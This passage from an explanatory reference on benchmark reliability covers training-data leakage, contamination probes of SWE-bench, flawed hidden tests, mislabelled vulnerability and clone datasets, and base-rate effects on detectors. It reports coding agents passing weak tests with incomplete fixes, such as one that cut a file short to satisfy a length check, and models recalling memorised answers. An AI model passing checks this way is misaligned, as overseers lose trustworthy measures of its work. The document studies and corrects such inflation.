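VulRepair is a model that repairs vulnerable functions, usually in C or C++. Its developers reported that 44% of its repairs matched the human fix exactly. Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, became suspicious when they saw repairs that required information found only in the fixed code. VulRepair's dataset combined two older collections, Big-Vul and CVEfixes, which overlap heavily, and nobody had removed the duplicates. The dataset had nevertheless earned a badge from the ACM, a professional society for computing, that is supposed to certify an independent audit.

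Yadav and Wilson first repeated the original experiment with six random seeds and got 40.4% on average. They then removed duplicates within each set, which left 5,183 training functions and 1,615 test functions. Almost half of the test functions (796) also appeared in the training set. The researchers tried removing these from the training set and, separately, from the test set.

| | Training functions | Test functions | VulRepair | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | UniXcoder |
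|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 6,776 | 1,706 | 40.4% | 33.2% | 38.5% | 41.0% |
| Shared functions removed from training | 4,387 | 1,615 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| Shared functions removed from test | 5,183 | 819 | 13.2% | 8.8% | 9.2% | 9.1% |

The 13% figure is closer to how the published model would perform on new functions, since the training set kept all its distinct examples. The 9% figure covers the whole test set, but the model was trained on 15% fewer examples. Either way, most of the reported success came from functions the model had trained on. VulRepair must have repaired roughly two-thirds of the shared functions to score 40.4% originally and 13.2% on the unseen ones. UniXcoder narrowly ranked first on the original data, but last once the shared functions were removed from training.

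These lower figures may still be too high, because Yadav and Wilson searched only for exact duplicates. When they ignored the tag that names each function's type of weakness, they found 923 shared functions, and VulRepair's scores fell further, to 7.1% and 10.3%. But the scoring rejects any correct repair written differently from the human one, so none of these percentages is the share of vulnerabilities a user would see fixed.

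Copies of test examples can also enter through an earlier stage of training. In a later project, VulRepair's developers trained a model on general bug fixes and then on vulnerabilities. Yadav and Wilson found 511 entries from the vulnerability test set in the bug-fix data. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) studies this kind of overlap between supposedly separate datasets, which is likely because so many of them come from GitHub.

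### Questioning a language model about the answers

Large language models are pretrained on a large part of the public internet, and their developers rarely let outsiders search that data. Without that access, outsiders have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it saw benchmark items or their solutions in training, which is known as contamination.

OpenAI had reason to check for memorised answers because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a new Django parameter called edit_only, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and correctly placed its introduction around Django 4.1.

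In February 2026 the company published a broader probe. For every task in SWE-bench Verified, it gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, then had GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail each reply contained beyond what the question had supplied. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer, and staff reviewed the published examples by hand.

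All three models reproduced details of some tasks. For the Django login task described earlier, GPT-5.2 received the identifier and part of the issue's title, which mentions only the username, and wrote the gold patch's exact condition, including its check for a missing password. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled word for word a four-line change to Astropy, an astronomy library, and the developers' comment above it. Gemini 3 Flash received only an identifier and produced the corrected pattern that Django uses to check usernames.

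The probe is strong evidence that contamination exists, but it doesn't show how much of a score comes from contamination. OpenAI published no rate for any model. The questioner had the answers, and although a judge screened for leaks, a model may complete a good hint through skill rather than memory. The Django login fix is short and conventional enough that some of it could be a guess. OpenAI excluded reasoning models and acknowledges that the three models it chose probably differ in capability, so the probe can't rank developers by how carefully they filter their data. The probe also differs from a benchmark run, where nobody gives the agent the task's identifier and asks what it remembers.

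OpenAI found that models which had seen a task were more likely to solve it, partly because they knew details that flawed tests required but the issue omitted. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It found fewer and milder cases of contamination there with the same probe, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has since reissued that benchmark with 642 tasks, 391 of them repaired.

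### Recall needs a comparison

A model may name the right file in a repository because it remembers the fix or because the file's name is obvious. *Cross-Context Verification* (Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tested models on files outside the benchmark. Models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% for external files, which suggests that memory alone does not explain the SWE-bench result.

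In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), Chen, Yang and colleagues had human experts reveal SWE-bench Verified issues piece by piece to four models that had no access to the code. The experts recorded any correct details the models gave before being shown them. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks gave clear evidence of leakage. That figure includes tasks where the model named only an affected file or function, which it could partly guess. For more than 18% of tasks, the models recalled patch content or test details, which are much harder to guess.

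Benchmark makers can run a simpler test of this kind themselves. *DVBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that verify chip designs, hid two passages in the written specifications of 60 tasks and asked four models to fill them in, counting only exact matches. Recovery was consistently low, and *DVBench* concludes that the risk of contamination is low. But exact matching misses near matches, and a model that cannot reproduce a task's wording may still remember its solution.

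Other checks compare solutions. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that passing answers to its test-writing tasks typically shared only about 10% of their added lines with the reference solutions. *Cross-Context Verification* has a model solve the same task several times in separate sessions, on the assumption that a memorised answer comes out the same each time. Both methods work best on long tasks with many possible solutions, because competent programmers working independently would also write similar two-line fixes.

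Sometimes the answer is in the task itself. Aleithan and colleagues, cited in *Cross-Context Verification*, screened successful SWE-bench patches by hand and found that 32.67% involved solutions given directly in the issue text or comments. As with copied libraries, whether to keep these tasks depends on the target population. Real bug reports do sometimes suggest a fix, so a team whose reports often do may want to keep some of them. An agent with internet access can also look up the published fix during the test, and checking its training data won't reveal this.

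### Estimating how many points contamination adds

The most direct way to estimate the effect of memorisation is to compare a model's performance on tasks from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. The model can't have memorised fixes written after that date. *Harness or Model?* (2026) notes that studies of this kind have found jumps in performance at the cutoff.

Such comparisons need many tasks. Suppose a model resolves 75% of 400 older tasks and 65% of 100 newer ones. The standard error of the difference is

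√(0.75 × 0.25/400 + 0.65 × 0.35/100) ≈ 5.2 percentage points

so the 95% interval for the ten-point gap runs from about 0 to 20. The gap may also have other causes. Newer tasks can come from different projects or simply be harder. Chen and colleagues object that benchmarks built only from recent issues are small and cover few types of issue. The cutoff itself can be uncertain as well, because providers sometimes replace a model with a newer version under the same name. *Harness or Model?* adds a check for such changes during its test runs.

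Chen and colleagues avoid comparing old tasks with new ones directly. They disguise each repository so that it behaves as before but looks unfamiliar:

1. A language model rewrites the issue, and another model and a human engineer check that the meaning is unchanged.
2. A translation layer renames the project's files, functions and classes. Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. The agent sees the new names, and the software turns its commands back into the old ones.
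3. A program reorders functions and classes within files wherever the order doesn't affect behaviour.
4. A language model rewrites the code near the bug in a different form, without fixing it.

After steps 3 and 4, the researchers run the benchmark's tests. They keep a version only if the tests that passed before still pass and the tests that expose the bug still fail.

A disguise might make the task harder even for a model with no memory of it. To measure that, the researchers also disguised tasks created after the models' release, taken from the March 2026 edition of SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new GitHub issues. The effect of familiarity is then the drop on old tasks minus the drop on new ones:

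familiarity effect = (A_old − A_old,disguised) − (A_new − A_new,disguised)

The resolve rates of the four models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points on SWE-bench Verified but stayed about the same on the new tasks. By the formula, familiarity therefore accounts for roughly the whole drop. Of the four steps, renaming lowered the rates most.

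That figure covers more than memorised answers, since a model that has learned Django's layout will find the right file faster whether or not the fix was in its training data. A company that builds on Django would get some of this benefit in its own work, but a bank with private COBOL would get none, so the disguised score is more relevant to the bank. The comparison also assumes that disguise makes old and new tasks harder to the same degree. If the new tasks come from less familiar projects, their original names may have helped little, and the control would then understate how much clear names help any reader. The agents needed more steps on the disguised new tasks, so the disguise adds some difficulty even where nothing was memorised. The estimates apply to four models, several of them small and cheap versions, so a buyer can't simply subtract 14 points from a newer model's score.

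### Keeping answers out of the training data

Once a developer knows which problems are suspect, it can drop them from the score. *SWE Atlas* describes how Anthropic, for the release of Claude Opus 4.7, screened three SWE-bench variants for signs of memorisation and left the flagged problems out of its headline numbers. This removes inflated results, but it also filters the benchmark again. If the flagged problems come mostly from famous projects, the remaining set covers a different mix of code. Two developers that flag different problems are also no longer reporting results on the same test.

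Benchmark makers can also plant canary strings, unusual marker texts that let developers find and exclude benchmark files when they assemble training data. These work only if every developer filters for them and everyone who reposts the tasks keeps them.

Private tasks give stronger protection. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) has experts write new tasks, checks them for similarity against 93 public benchmark datasets, and keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private. However, outsiders can't check the private tasks for errors. Testing a hosted model also means sending the tasks to the company that runs it, so a benchmark maker needs the company to agree not to train on them.

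## Checking the labels and tests that decide what is correct

A model's score can be misleading even if the model has never seen the test items. Errors in a classifier's labels or in a coding agent's hidden tests can raise or lower the score.

Write a for the share of items the model really gets right, r for the share of its correct outputs that the key rejects, and w for the share of its wrong outputs that the key accepts. Then

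measured score = a · (1 − r) + (1 − a) · w

and the key shifts the score by

measured score − a = (1 − a) · w − a · r

Suppose an answer key rejects 10% of correct outputs and accepts 20% of wrong ones. A model that solves 30% of the items then scores 41%, and a model that solves 90% scores 83%. The weaker model gains 11 points because the key accepts some of its many wrong outputs, while the stronger model loses 7 points because most of its outputs are correct and the key rejects some of them.

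To find out whether a benchmark passes wrong outputs or fails correct ones, someone has to regrade the outputs. Regrading passes can only lower a score, and regrading failures can only raise it. Most audits regrade only one of these groups, so readers should check which one.

### How a security fix becomes a "vulnerable" label

Nobody can certify that a function has no security holes, so people who build vulnerability datasets infer labels from a project's history. They find a commit (a saved change) that fixed a vulnerability and take the code from before that commit. They label every function the commit changed "vulnerable" and the other functions in the same files "not vulnerable". If a developer repairs an overflow in one function and tidies up three others in the same commit, this rule labels all four "vulnerable", and three of those labels are wrong.

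Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, checked four C and C++ datasets whose labels came from different methods. They drew 70 functions labelled "vulnerable" from each dataset. For each function, two of the researchers, each with two to five years of security experience, independently read the fix, its description and the whole function, and judged whether the changed lines were related to the reported vulnerability. They discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

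| Dataset | Source of the labels | Functions | Wrong "vulnerable" labels in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | Commits found by keyword, then filtered by hand | 27,318 | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| Big-Vul | Fixes linked from public vulnerability reports | 188,636 | 32 of 70 (46%) |
| D2A | Code-scanner warnings that disappeared after a fix | 1,295,623 | 50 of 70 (71%) |
| Juliet | Artificial programs written to contain known flaws | 253,002 | 0 of 70 |

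In Big-Vul, almost half of the wrong labels came from commits that did not fix the reported vulnerability, especially in Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. The rest came from irrelevant edits, such as style changes, and from clean-up made alongside a real fix but outside the vulnerable code. Devign's commits were checked by hand, but some refactoring was still mislabeled. All of the D2A errors came from misidentified fixes. Its builders had searched for words like "memory", which appear in many commits unrelated to security, and over 97% of the scanner warnings they used were of the scanner's least reliable class.

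With 70 items per dataset, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 9 to 12 points. The researchers counted ambiguous cases as correct, so the real error rates may be somewhat higher. They also didn't check the "not vulnerable" labels. Some of those must be wrong too, since a function may contain a vulnerability that nobody has reported yet.

Croft and colleagues then trained LineVul, a neural vulnerability detector, on each real-world dataset and tested it on the functions they had checked. All of these functions were originally labelled "vulnerable", so every flag counted as correct and precision was 100% by construction. With the corrected labels, precision fell by 29% on Devign, 50% on Big-Vul and 80% on D2A, because those shares of LineVul's flags were on functions without the reported vulnerability. A detector that could recognise real vulnerabilities would have flagged mislabelled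 functions less often, so they would have made up a smaller share of its flags than of the whole sample. In all three datasets, their share of the flags was slightly higher. The samples are too small to read much into the difference, but LineVul clearly wasn't avoiding the mislabelled functions.

So the detector had learned to reproduce the labelling process, including its mistakes, and this raised its benchmark score. A perfect detector would have flagged only the 38 functions in the Big-Vul sample that really were vulnerable, for a measured recall of 54%. Researchers who tune their models to the published labels may therefore be moving away from better detectors.

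### BigCloneBench

Label errors do even more damage in clone detection, the task of finding pieces of code that do the same thing. Some clones are near copies, which a program can find by comparing text. Semantic clones look different but behave alike, such as two sorting functions written independently.

BigCloneBench is a large collection of Java methods that researchers have used for years to train and score models that detect code clones. Its makers tagged methods by functionality, such as copying a file, and treated methods with the same tag as clones. As a result, a method that copies a file while installing a program can be labeled a clone of one that copies a file while sending an email, even though the two methods do different things.

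In *BigCloneBench Considered Harmful for Machine Learning* (2022), Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul inspected a sample of the pairs with little shared syntax, which researchers use to test semantic clone detection, and found that 86% were not clones. In a follow-up with two raters, *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025), they put the share at 93.9%, with a confidence interval of 91.5% to 96.2%. Even if the dataset's labels were correct for all 42 pairs on which the raters initially disagreed, 84.4% of the pairs would still be mislabelled. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul also reviewed 179 papers that used the dataset and concluded that the wrong labels threaten the results of more than two-thirds of them.

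A model that judged these pairs correctly would call about 94% of them non-clones, so its recall on the benchmark would be about 6%. High published scores therefore need another explanation. *Assessing and Improving an Evaluation Dataset for Detecting Semantic Code Clones* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes a deliberately simple model that uses only the names appearing in each piece of code. It did about as well on BigCloneBench as the leading neural models. Two methods that copy files tend to use the same library names, which is enough to predict the tag.

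BigCloneBench was meant mainly to measure how many known clones a conventional tool finds. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul object to its use as ground truth for learning code similarity, and a buyer should give no weight to a semantic-clone score based on it.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

SWE-bench reuses tests that developers wrote to confirm that their own fixes worked. Those developers had no reason to make the tests accept every other working fix.

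In the February 2026 post that ended its use of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, which is 82 of them:

- **Too narrow (49 tasks).** The tests require an implementation detail the agent couldn't know about. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the issue asks for type hints to appear in generated diagrams. The tests import a function named get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution without a function of that name crashes before the tests start.
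- **Too wide (26 tasks).** The tests check behaviour that the description leaves out. One pull request to sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate problems with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The agent sees the description of only one, and often fixes it correctly and fails the tests for the other two.
- **Other flaws (7 tasks).**

Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed. They took the 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions had solved, checked 40 by hand and judged 14 of them (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark. They reached 10% by assuming that tasks solved by only one or two submissions had similar problems. With only 40 tasks checked, the true rate among the 85 could plausibly have been from 22% to 50%.

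The 82 tasks OpenAI judged flawed make up 16.4% of the 500. It didn't review 362 of the 500, so 16.4% is a minimum by its standards. The two audits used different cutoffs for hard tasks, and OpenAI used more reviewers. Both reviewed only tasks that models fail. A model can also pass a flawed task, for instance by guessing the project's convention or remembering the original fix, and both audits were less likely to include such tasks.

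Later scores suggest that this happens often. If 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed, a model that solves every other task and none of those scores 83.6%. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, or 475 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82, which OpenAI had described as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. Memorised answers may explain many of those passes, and some of the tasks may have been less broken than the reviewers thought. In either case, the points above 83.6% are not good evidence of skill at fixing bugs.

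### The SWE-bench Pro audit

OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended as the replacement, and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and marked 286 as suspicious. Those 286 tasks then went through two parallel reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and each formed a view from the description, tests and reference solution before they could see the automated analysis.

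The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while the engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The 445 tasks that passed the filter did not get the same scrutiny, so the true share may be higher.

Some of the flaws make tasks easier to pass. The engineers named tests that check too little of the requested feature as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents' review put the figure at 4.1%. The best model had passed 80.3% of the benchmark. Even if it solved every sound task, between 8 and 14 points of its score must have come from broken tasks, depending on which review is used to identify them.

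OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, as Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, so outsiders can't exclude the broken tasks and recompute a published score. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes the unstated requirements in its tests and a second score on any cleaner subset.

### Measuring unstated requirements

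Human audits of this size are expensive, so Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tried to automate the search for over-strict tests. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the description given to the agent and the tests that decide whether the problem is fixed, but not the original fix. Each model judges whether the tests would accept every correct fix written by competent developers who know the repository and have read the description. It gives a score from 1, where the tests check what the description says, to 4, where they depend on how the original developers wrote the fix. The method flags a task only if both models score it 3 or 4.

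One of the flagged tasks is to stop a Django date widget from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The hidden test requires the widget to return the exact text "0-0-0", which does not appear in the issue. The widget normally returns whatever the user typed when a date is invalid. An agent that does the same for enormous years fixes the crash but fails the test.

Aggarwal and Hu validated the method on 206 tasks that earlier audits and agent results had already classified. It flagged 89% of the over-strict tasks and 4% of the sound ones. It then flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro. A flag rate mixes real cases with false alarms, and a standard correction separates them:

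true share = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (recall − false-flag rate)

For Verified this gives (0.234 − 0.043) / (0.893 − 0.043), or about 22%, so false alarms make little difference. The correction assumes that the method is as accurate on the whole benchmark as on the validation tasks, which were mostly clear cases.

The 30 best submissions to Verified resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. To check whether the tests caused this gap, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the over-strict requirements and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed on flagged tasks. Of these, 61% passed, which would add 33 to 60 tasks, or 7 to 12 percentage points, to each submission's score.

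Loosening a test can also let wrong patches through. When the researchers made Claude loosen the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. So up to about half of the 61% might reflect excessive loosening. This is a pessimistic reading, because Claude left all of those tests unchanged when it had the choice.

### Tests that accept incomplete fixes

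A typical SWE-bench task has a single test for whether the bug is gone, and an agent can pass it while leaving much of the problem unsolved. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such cases among passing runs on five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE. For each run, an AI agent breaks the task description into requirements and looks for ones that the official tests miss and the submitted code may violate. It then writes a test for each suspected violation. The test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the submitted code fails it. A second agent, working from the task description rather than the reference solution, discards any test that requires something the description doesn't.

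Of 4,487 passing runs, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one such test. The resolve rate over all 8,862 runs fell from 50.6% to 33.2%. In one DeepSWE run, an official test checked only that one compressed file was shorter than another. The agent's code cut the file short, which made it invalid.

Yao and colleagues regraded only passes, so the 33.2% is not the true resolve rate. Some of the failed runs were presumably correct fixes that over-strict tests had rejected, and counting them would raise the figure. The audit also relies on language models to decide what the description requires, but its safeguards matter. PatchDiff, an earlier method, looked for any difference in behaviour between an agent's patch and the human one, and Yao and colleagues report that reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the differing patches as wrong. Many of the rest may have been legitimate alternatives.

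*SWE-ABS* (2026) adds tests to SWE-bench Verified before grading submissions. It covers code that the original tests never run, then generates plausible but wrong patches and writes tests to catch them. The added tests rejected about 20% of the patches from the top 30 submissions that the original tests had accepted. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 46 had faulty logic, 29 fixed the reported case but missed related ones, and the remaining 25 mostly mishandled data types or unusual inputs. *SWE-ABS* found no link between how hard a task is and how strong its tests are, so keeping only difficult tasks wouldn't fix weak testing. *SWE-Proof* (2026) compared the hidden tests with formal verification, in which a computer proves that code meets a precise specification, and found that the tests miss around a quarter of the defects that the proofs catch.

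Better tests still check only whether the code works. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers reject many patches that pass the tests.

### Whether rankings survive

Buyers comparing models may care more about the order than the exact scores. The formula at the start of this section implies that if the key's error rates r and w are the same for two models, the gap between their measured scores is the true gap multiplied by (1 − r − w). With the earlier rates of 10% and 20%, a true gap of 60 points is measured as 42. The better model still scores higher as long as r and w add up to less than 100%.

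The rates differ from model to model. With Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests, one submission passed 33 more tasks and another passed 60 more, a difference of more than 5 percentage points, which is enough to reorder a crowded leaderboard. With the stronger *SWE-ABS* tests, all 30 top submissions changed rank. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) cites another study in which removing flawed tasks shifted the rankings and raised the average Verified score by 9.9%.

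The same problem affects benchmarks that grade database queries. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of the reference answers are wrong in the development set of BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into queries. With that many errors, the benchmark could not reliably separate the first-placed system from any of the next 20. This supports trusting large gaps and ignoring the order of models within a few points of each other.

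Even with a correct answer key, errors in the surrounding software can produce a wrong ranking. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) traced four errors in how public leaderboards ran, logged, priced or stored results, and they were large enough to change the rankings.

### Auditing a sample

A team can estimate the errors in a benchmark's answer key without reading every item. The procedure below regrades a model's outputs. To check a dataset's labels instead, reviewers would judge the labelled items directly.

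1. **Run the reference solution on every task.** The tests should pass with it and fail without it. This is cheap and catches tasks that have broken since their release. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an audit of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, found that AI reviewers often disagreed about whether a task had broken in this way, while running the reference solution settled the question each time. On benchmarks that grade speed, the reference fix also has to be faster on the team's own machines, which *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) treats as something to test rather than assume.
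2. **Write down what counts as an error.** Reviewers need a rule for the borderline cases, such as a test that requires the project's usual wording for an error message.
3. **Sample passes and failures separately, at random.** For a margin of error E at 95% confidence, the sample size is n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / E², where p is the expected error rate. With p at 50%, the most cautious choice, a margin of 10 points takes 96 items and a margin of 5 points takes 385.
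4. **Have two people review each item independently.** They should see the task and the model's output but not the benchmark's verdict, since a "pass" or "fail" is hard to ignore.
5. **Measure their agreement, then settle the disagreements.** A third reviewer or a discussion can decide each case. The team should also report the error rate under the assumption that every disputed item was correct, as Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul did, because it shows how much the result depends on those decisions.

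Raw agreement can look better than it is, because two reviewers who call most items fine will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers agree on 84% of items and each marks 25% as errors, they would agree on 62.5% by chance (0.25² + 0.75²), so κ is (0.84 − 0.625) / 0.375, or 0.57. Croft and colleagues reached 0.63, which they describe as moderate to strong. A much lower value usually means the rule from step 2 is too vague.

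Take a model that passes 300 of a benchmark's 500 tasks, a score of 60%. A team reviews 100 of the passes and 100 of the failures, and finds that 22 of the passes are wrong and 15 of the failures are correct. The corrected score is

0.6 × 0.78 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 52.8%

and its standard error is

√(0.6² × 0.22 × 0.78/100 + 0.4² × 0.15 × 0.85/100) ≈ 2.9 percentage points

so the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 58%. The published 60% lies outside it, and weak tests do more damage here than strict ones. If reviewers find no errors at all, the upper limit is about 3/n. Croft and colleagues found none in 70 Juliet labels, so up to about 4% of its "vulnerable" labels could still be wrong.

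Language models can do some of the reviewing, but a team should first test them on items it already knows to be sound or flawed. In Aggarwal and Hu's validation, GPT-6.1 Sol alone wrongly flagged 18% of the sound tasks, and requiring a second model to agree cut that to 4%.

If the team reviews only failures and drops the tasks whose tests are unfair, the score can only rise. In the example, about 30 of the 200 failures are correct fixes. Dropping those tasks leaves 300 passes out of 470, or 64%, which is further from the corrected 53% than the original 60%.

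## Checking class proportions and shortcuts in detection benchmarks

A vulnerability detector can score well on a dataset with correct labels and still be of little use on a real codebase. Test sets usually have a much higher proportion of vulnerable functions than ordinary code does, which makes the detector's alarms look more reliable than they will be in practice. The vulnerable functions may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to security, such as their length or the names they use. A model can learn these differences, called shortcuts, without learning anything about vulnerabilities.

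### Why alarms are less reliable when vulnerabilities are rare

The base rate, p, is the share of functions that are vulnerable. Write r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-vulnerable functions that the detector flags. In a codebase of N functions, pN are vulnerable and the detector flags r · pN of them. It also flags f · (1 − p)N of the others. N appears in both numbers, so it cancels out of the precision:

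precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If half of 10,000 functions are vulnerable, it raises 4,500 correct alarms and 500 false ones, so its precision is 90%. If only 100 of them are vulnerable, it raises 90 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so its precision is about 8%. Its accuracy is 90% in both cases. The imaginary detector from the start of this reference caught 80% of the vulnerable functions in a balanced test set and flagged 40% of the patched ones. The same change in proportions would lower its precision from 67% to 2%.

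The table shows the precision of a detector with 90% recall at several base rates.

| Base rate | False-alarm rate 10% | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.12% | 1% | 10% | 52% |

A firm can also turn the formula around. If it wants a precision of at least P, the false-alarm rate can be no higher than

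f = pr(1 − P) / (P(1 − p))

With a base rate of 1% and a recall of 90%, at least half the alarms will be real only if the false-alarm rate is about 0.9% or lower. Few firms know their base rate, but past vulnerability reports give a minimum, and a firm can calculate the precision for several plausible base rates.

When 1% of functions are vulnerable, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate, so accuracy is not a useful measure. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) recommends fixing a tolerable false-alarm rate, 0.5% in its experiments, and reporting the share of vulnerable functions the detector misses at that rate. CodeBERT, trained and tested on Big-Vul, had an accuracy of 96% and an F1 of 0.63, but it missed 82% of the vulnerable functions at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

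### Real-Vul: scanning ten whole projects

In *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*, Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called Real-Vul to imitate a scan of complete projects. They chose the ten projects with the most vulnerable functions in Big-Vul, including Chromium, the Linux kernel and the encryption library OpenSSL. They sorted the vulnerable functions by the date of the fix and kept the latest 20% for testing. Then they took a copy of each project from after its last fix and added all the other functions in it. The test set has 1,110 vulnerable functions and 913,249 others, so the base rate of known vulnerabilities is 0.12%. They call the others "uncertain" because some may contain vulnerabilities that nobody has reported.

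They first reproduced the published results of four detectors on their original datasets, then ran the detectors on Real-Vul. Finally, they retrained the detectors on Real-Vul's older functions, with equal numbers of vulnerable and uncertain examples.

| Detector | Precision / recall on its own dataset | Precision / recall on Real-Vul | Precision / recall on Real-Vul after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
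| DeepWukong | 87% / 98% | 1% / 87% | 1% / 53% |
| LineVul | 96% / 84% | 1% / 90% | 11% / 99% |
| ReVeal | 29% / 59% | 10% / 80% | 31% / 45% |
| IVDetect | 39% / 63% | 2% / 84% | 8% / 32% |

LineVul's precision fell the most, by 95 points, and DeepWukong's F1 fell the most, from 93% to 2%. DeepWukong's own dataset consists of artificial programs, and the researchers retrained the model on Big-Vul before this test, so its drop also reflects the move from artificial to real code.

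LineVul raised 114,629 false alarms and about 1,000 correct ones. Dismissing the false alarms at ten minutes each would take an engineer around 19,000 hours. Some of them may be real, unreported vulnerabilities, but more than 10,000 would have to be real for precision to reach 10%. The false-alarm counts for the other three detectors look too high for their reported accuracy, perhaps because those detectors cut functions into smaller pieces. LineVul's results are therefore the safest to rely on.

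Class proportions explain only part of LineVul's drop. Its results on its own dataset imply a false-alarm rate of at most about 1%. A detector with that rate and a recall of 90% would still have a precision of about 10% on Real-Vul, as the table of base rates shows. LineVul's false-alarm rate on Real-Vul was about 12.5%, so the model also got worse at recognising code that isn't vulnerable. Big-Vul takes its non-vulnerable functions from the commits that fixed vulnerabilities, so the model's training data included little of the ordinary code that makes up most of a project. Correcting a benchmark's precision with the formula alone is therefore likely to overestimate it.

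When trained on Real-Vul's natural class proportions, DeepWukong and LineVul reached 99% accuracy with 0% recall, because labeling all code safe is almost always correct at those proportions.

### Judging a function without its callers

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, question whether the usual test makes sense. In 88% of the 81 papers they surveyed, the task was to decide whether a single function contains a vulnerability, without seeing any other code. The papers covered machine learning for vulnerability detection and were published from 2020 to 2024 at leading software engineering and security venues. *Direction for Detection* (Ristea, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 87 highly cited works, puts the share at 63% and finds no significant upward trend in reported F1 scores on the three most popular datasets.

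Risse and colleagues then checked how often a function alone contains enough information to tell whether it is vulnerable. They drew 100 functions labelled "vulnerable" from each of three datasets, Big-Vul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours on them, reading each fix and any public report of the vulnerability. Many of the labels were wrong, and 151 of the 300 functions were actually vulnerable. For all 151, the researchers needed information from outside the function to tell that it was vulnerable. They initially agreed on 98% of these judgements.

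One example is CVE-2021-29599, a publicly catalogued vulnerability in TensorFlow Lite, which runs machine-learning models on small devices. The affected function divides an input into equal parts, and the calling code supplies the number of parts, num_splits. If num_splits is zero, the program divides by zero and crashes. The function is harmless if every caller checks for zero first, so a reader who sees only the function can't tell whether it is vulnerable.

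In 40% to 47% of the vulnerable functions, depending on the dataset, the missing information was what callers pass in. In 43% to 52%, it was the behaviour of another function. The rest depended on other context, such as type declarations, global settings or the user's system.

The researchers also took 90 functions labelled "secure" and tried to invent a plausible setting in which each would be vulnerable. They succeeded for 82. Counting these and the 151, for more than 90% of the functions a reader could not tell from the code alone whether the function was vulnerable.

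The finding is about certainty, but a detector only has to guess well. A function that divides by an unchecked argument is more likely to be vulnerable than one that checks it first, even if neither case is certain. Inventing a context in which a function does harm is also fairly easy in C, where many functions crash when passed a null pointer, and the sample is mostly C code from three datasets. Still, a model that is nearly always right when the code doesn't settle the answer is probably using something other than evidence of a vulnerability.

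### A deliberately weak baseline

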